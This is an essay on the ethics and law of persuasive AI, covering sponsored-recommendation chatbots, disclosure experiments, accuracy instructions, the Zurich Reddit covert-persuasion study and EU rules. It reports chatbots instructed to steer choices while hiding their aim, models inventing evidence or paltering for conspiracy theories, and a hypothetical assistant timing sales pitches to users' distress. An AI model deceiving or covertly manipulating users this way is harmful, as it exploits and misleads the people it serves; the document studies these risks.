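The answer is clearer under the 1999 principles. Salespeople in shops earn commission too, but their customers know it. A friend who had listened to someone's troubles for two years and secretly took a commission on the mattress that person bought would be behaving badly. The assistant resembles the friend, so a hidden commission would be wrong in ordinary persuasion and also violates the principle of disclosure. To satisfy the golden rule, the assistant's designers would have to be willing to let it steer their own purchases on the same terms.

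The privacy principles are less helpful. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call a technology that passes on personal information a "big brother" and one that does not a "little sister". They consider the little sister less of a threat. An assistant that shares nothing is a little sister, but it can still use all the information it has to serve its owner's interests.

Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, assessed an earlier, similar case, Amazon's Gold Box. Once a day, it offered each customer ten discounted products, based partly on past purchases, with a countdown of at most an hour. They thought that most people would accept these methods as long as Amazon didn't hide them, and worried more about where the data might end up. The wish to sell was obvious in the Gold Box, however, and is much less so when a trusted assistant answers a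 question. Berdichevsky and colleagues also reduced the eight principles to five and dropped the exception that let persuaders with good causes avoid disclosure.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something close to the commission case. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

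Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which books. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books participants named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
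| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The persuasive chatbot (61 per cent) and the search engine (22 per cent) differed in both interface and instructions. The neutral chatbot did only slightly better than the search engine, so the instruction to persuade accounts for about 34 points of the 39-point gap. Only 22.3 per cent of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though those who did could usually say which books it had favoured. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim lowered that share to 14.6 per cent, but also made the chatbot less persuasive because it used fewer persuasive techniques.

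The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on choices, but they may still have helped. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a 12 percentage point drop in sponsored choices to a 1 point rise. The labelled group took part in a separate experiment about two weeks after the unlabelled group, so the comparison between them wasn't fully randomised.

The transcripts suggest that labels might do little because a label on a sponsored book doesn't show that the chatbot has treated the other books unfairly. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also disparaged the others by adding caveats or giving them only a flat description. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so the tactics may not be the cause.

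Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, so perhaps one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. Most of them evidently didn't feel badly misled. But choosing the wrong free book does little harm, so a choice of mattress or pension would be a harder test. These chatbots also had no memory of their users.

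### Why an AI label does less than a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everybody, and the researchers changed only what participants saw around the chat:

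- The control group saw no label, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- The second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and support rose by 13.1 points.
- The third group saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points.

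The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said they had talked to one, and nearly 30 per cent of the control group falsely remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite two earlier studies with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI.

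The card told people what the chatbot was trying to do to them, which they hadn't known. As Friestad and Wright's model predicts, people who had read it were more aware of the persuasion attempt and reported arguing back more. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were no angrier and didn't leave the conversation sooner. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

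It isn't clear which part of the card mattered most. All three groups knew they were hearing from a campaign that promoted the policy, so they already had a fair idea of its purpose. The most damaging part may have been learning that someone had told the chatbot to hide its goal. If so, a campaign that gave no such order and openly said "this chatbot will try to persuade you" might lose much less than half of its effect. An experiment could test this by telling some people only the chatbot's aim, and others both the aim and the order to conceal it.

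Shoppers in the bookshop experiment also received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, but it apparently had less effect. This may be because the warning didn't reveal the chatbot's methods, or people may care less about who influences their choice of a free novel than about who influences their politics. Showing shoppers the chatbot's instructions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

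Disclosure may also become less effective as people get used to it. People see so many cookie notices that they dismiss them unread, and they could do the same with a card about a chatbot's instructions. Disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Telling a model to be accurate

Another safeguard is to restrict what the chatbot may say. Inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones, so listeners can't be relied on to reject them. Costello and colleagues tested this safeguard on conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it.

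| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief (points out of 100) | False claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6 |

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect by roughly two-thirds when it argued for a theory. The instruction made no significant difference when the model argued against one. The effect was then 11 points, compared with about 12 or 13 in the earlier experiments. Honest persuaders may therefore lose little persuasive effect by following the instruction.

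Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. Most of its claims in those conversations were true, but it selected suggestive facts and left out the context, a practice philosophers call paltering. Fact-checking each sentence separately would therefore find few errors.

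The last four models in the table had explicit permission to invent evidence, and three of them did so freely. The exception, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the order to mislead and argued against the conspiracy theory instead. This matters because a dishonest operator will leave out any instruction to be accurate, but a safeguard that the developer builds into the model protects people whether or not the operator is honest.

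Accuracy would probably be a weaker safeguard in politics than it is with conspiracy theories. In Costello and colleagues' fact-checking, 91 per cent of the participants' theories were rated false, so a model limited to true statements could say little to support them. It could say many true things for or against a higher minimum wage. The mattress assistant could also praise the sponsored brand accurately without ever mentioning the better one.

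Corrections also helped. After a second AI rebutted the false claims, people in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew exactly what the first AI had told people and provided the rebuttal immediately, which does not happen when someone talks to a dishonest chatbot at home.

### The Reddit experiment and consent

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in research, even if they didn't know its purpose. But from late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to try to persuade Reddit users on r/ChangeMyView, without their consent. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the user's age, sex, location and politics from their posting history. They told the forum's moderators only after they had finished.

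In their defence, the researchers said that the experiment mattered to society, that it would not have worked if people had known about it, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Users of that forum also ask strangers to change their minds, so in one sense they had invited persuasion.

But they had invited it from people, and the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments. Someone who wants to hear counter-arguments hasn't thereby agreed to hear a made-up account of rape, or to let a program profile him so that it can argue more effectively. The researchers even told the AI that the users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion on the same forum without experimenting on its users. After the protests, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

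The case shows that a person can consent to being persuaded without consenting to who does it, what the persuader knows about them or whether the persuader may lie. Users of an assistant could be in the same position, since asking for advice about mattresses does not mean agreeing to a sales pitch. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn therefore recommend that commercial persuaders disclose their sponsors and aims, obtain meaningful consent to personalised persuasion and give people an easy way to decline it.

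### Is personalised influence manipulation?

The answer depends partly on how manipulation is defined. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes a common distinction in bioethics, in which persuasion uses reason and argument, coercion uses force, and manipulation is everything in between. By that definition, a cheerful tune that reminds a patient to take a pill is manipulative, which seems too strict. *Do Persuasive Designs Make Smartphones More Addictive?* (2021) reports a narrower definition from the philosopher Jilles Smids, in which manipulation means influencing people in ways they are not aware of and can't control.

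Critics think that Fogg's field avoided the question of manipulation by defining persuasive technology to exclude deception and coercion. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* quotes the researcher Knowles, who writes that whether these techniques are manipulative "has escaped serious scrutiny" in computing. According to *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, Kampik and colleagues proposed a definition that drops this exclusion and covers any information system that proactively affects behaviour, "in or against the interests of its users".

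The objection to personalised influence is that it can find and exploit private weaknesses. *Algorithmic seduction* argues that AI can exploit passing emotional states that weaken people's self-control, and that formal consent does nothing to prevent this. For example, an assistant that detects when its user is upset could save its offers for those times. The user might have agreed to its terms of service two years earlier, in a better mood, without foreseeing this use.

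The case for using personal information to persuade people is that they often want help suited to them. A smoker who signs up for text messages to help him quit has chosen that goal, and messages that take account of when he usually smokes serve it better than ones that don't. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander give the example of someone who learns that a stranger lacks iron and so recommends spinach.

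The spinach example suggests a way to tell good uses of personal information from bad ones. The stranger's iron deficiency is a reason for him to eat spinach, and he would agree if he knew the whole story. Being upset at midnight gives a man no reason to buy a mattress and makes him less able to consider whether he needs one. Personalisation is therefore manipulative when it uses information to weaken someone's judgement, but not when it gives them something relevant to consider.

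One practical test of an influence is whether it would still work if the person knew about it. Most smokers who sign up for messages would be glad to learn how the timing works, but few people would keep an assistant after learning that it times its appeals for when they are miserable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, about half of the chatbot's effect persisted despite disclosure. The test can't determine whether the other half was objectionable, because people may also reject a sound argument when they dislike the person making it.

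The goals a person chooses can also conflict. The same man may want to save money and to buy a new mattress tonight, and an assistant that earns commission has a financial incentive to favor the purchase.

Personalising political conversations makes them only slightly more persuasive on average, which is somewhat reassuring. But this result comes from ordinary adults discussing policy, so it is weak evidence about a lonely or addicted person whose assistant has precise information about what he finds hard to resist. A small average effect could easily hide serious harm to a few such people.

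### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for manipulation and transparency. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough.

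Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. These grounds don't include temporary distress, such as being upset late at night.

The requirement of significant harm almost certainly excludes steering somebody towards a $7 novel, even if he never notices. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The commission-earning assistant would probably break Article 5 only if it did something like repeatedly talking people in debt into purchases they couldn't afford. Hidden advertising can still be illegal under EU consumer law, but the bookshop experiment suggests that a "Sponsored" label might not change many choices.

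Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. This helps when a machine could pass for a person, as on the telephone or in a forum. It does little about a persuasive chatbot that everyone already recognises as an AI, because the company could comply fully without making the chatbot any less persuasive.

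Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's regulation on political advertising is a better model. It requires advertisements to include the sponsor's name and, if they are targeted using personal data, the main targeting criteria. It doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require them to disclose the goals their operators have given them. Salvi and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough for shopping assistants. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether, having outsiders audit the assistants' instructions, or restricting the techniques the assistants may use.

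### How AI developers treat persuasion

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, but removed it from the April 2025 version. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

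The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it.

These documents mainly cover disasters, such as a campaign that misleads a whole population. An assistant that nudges each of its users towards a slightly worse mattress would fall far below their thresholds, however many users it had. Consumer law and the company's own advertising rules mostly govern whether it may do so.
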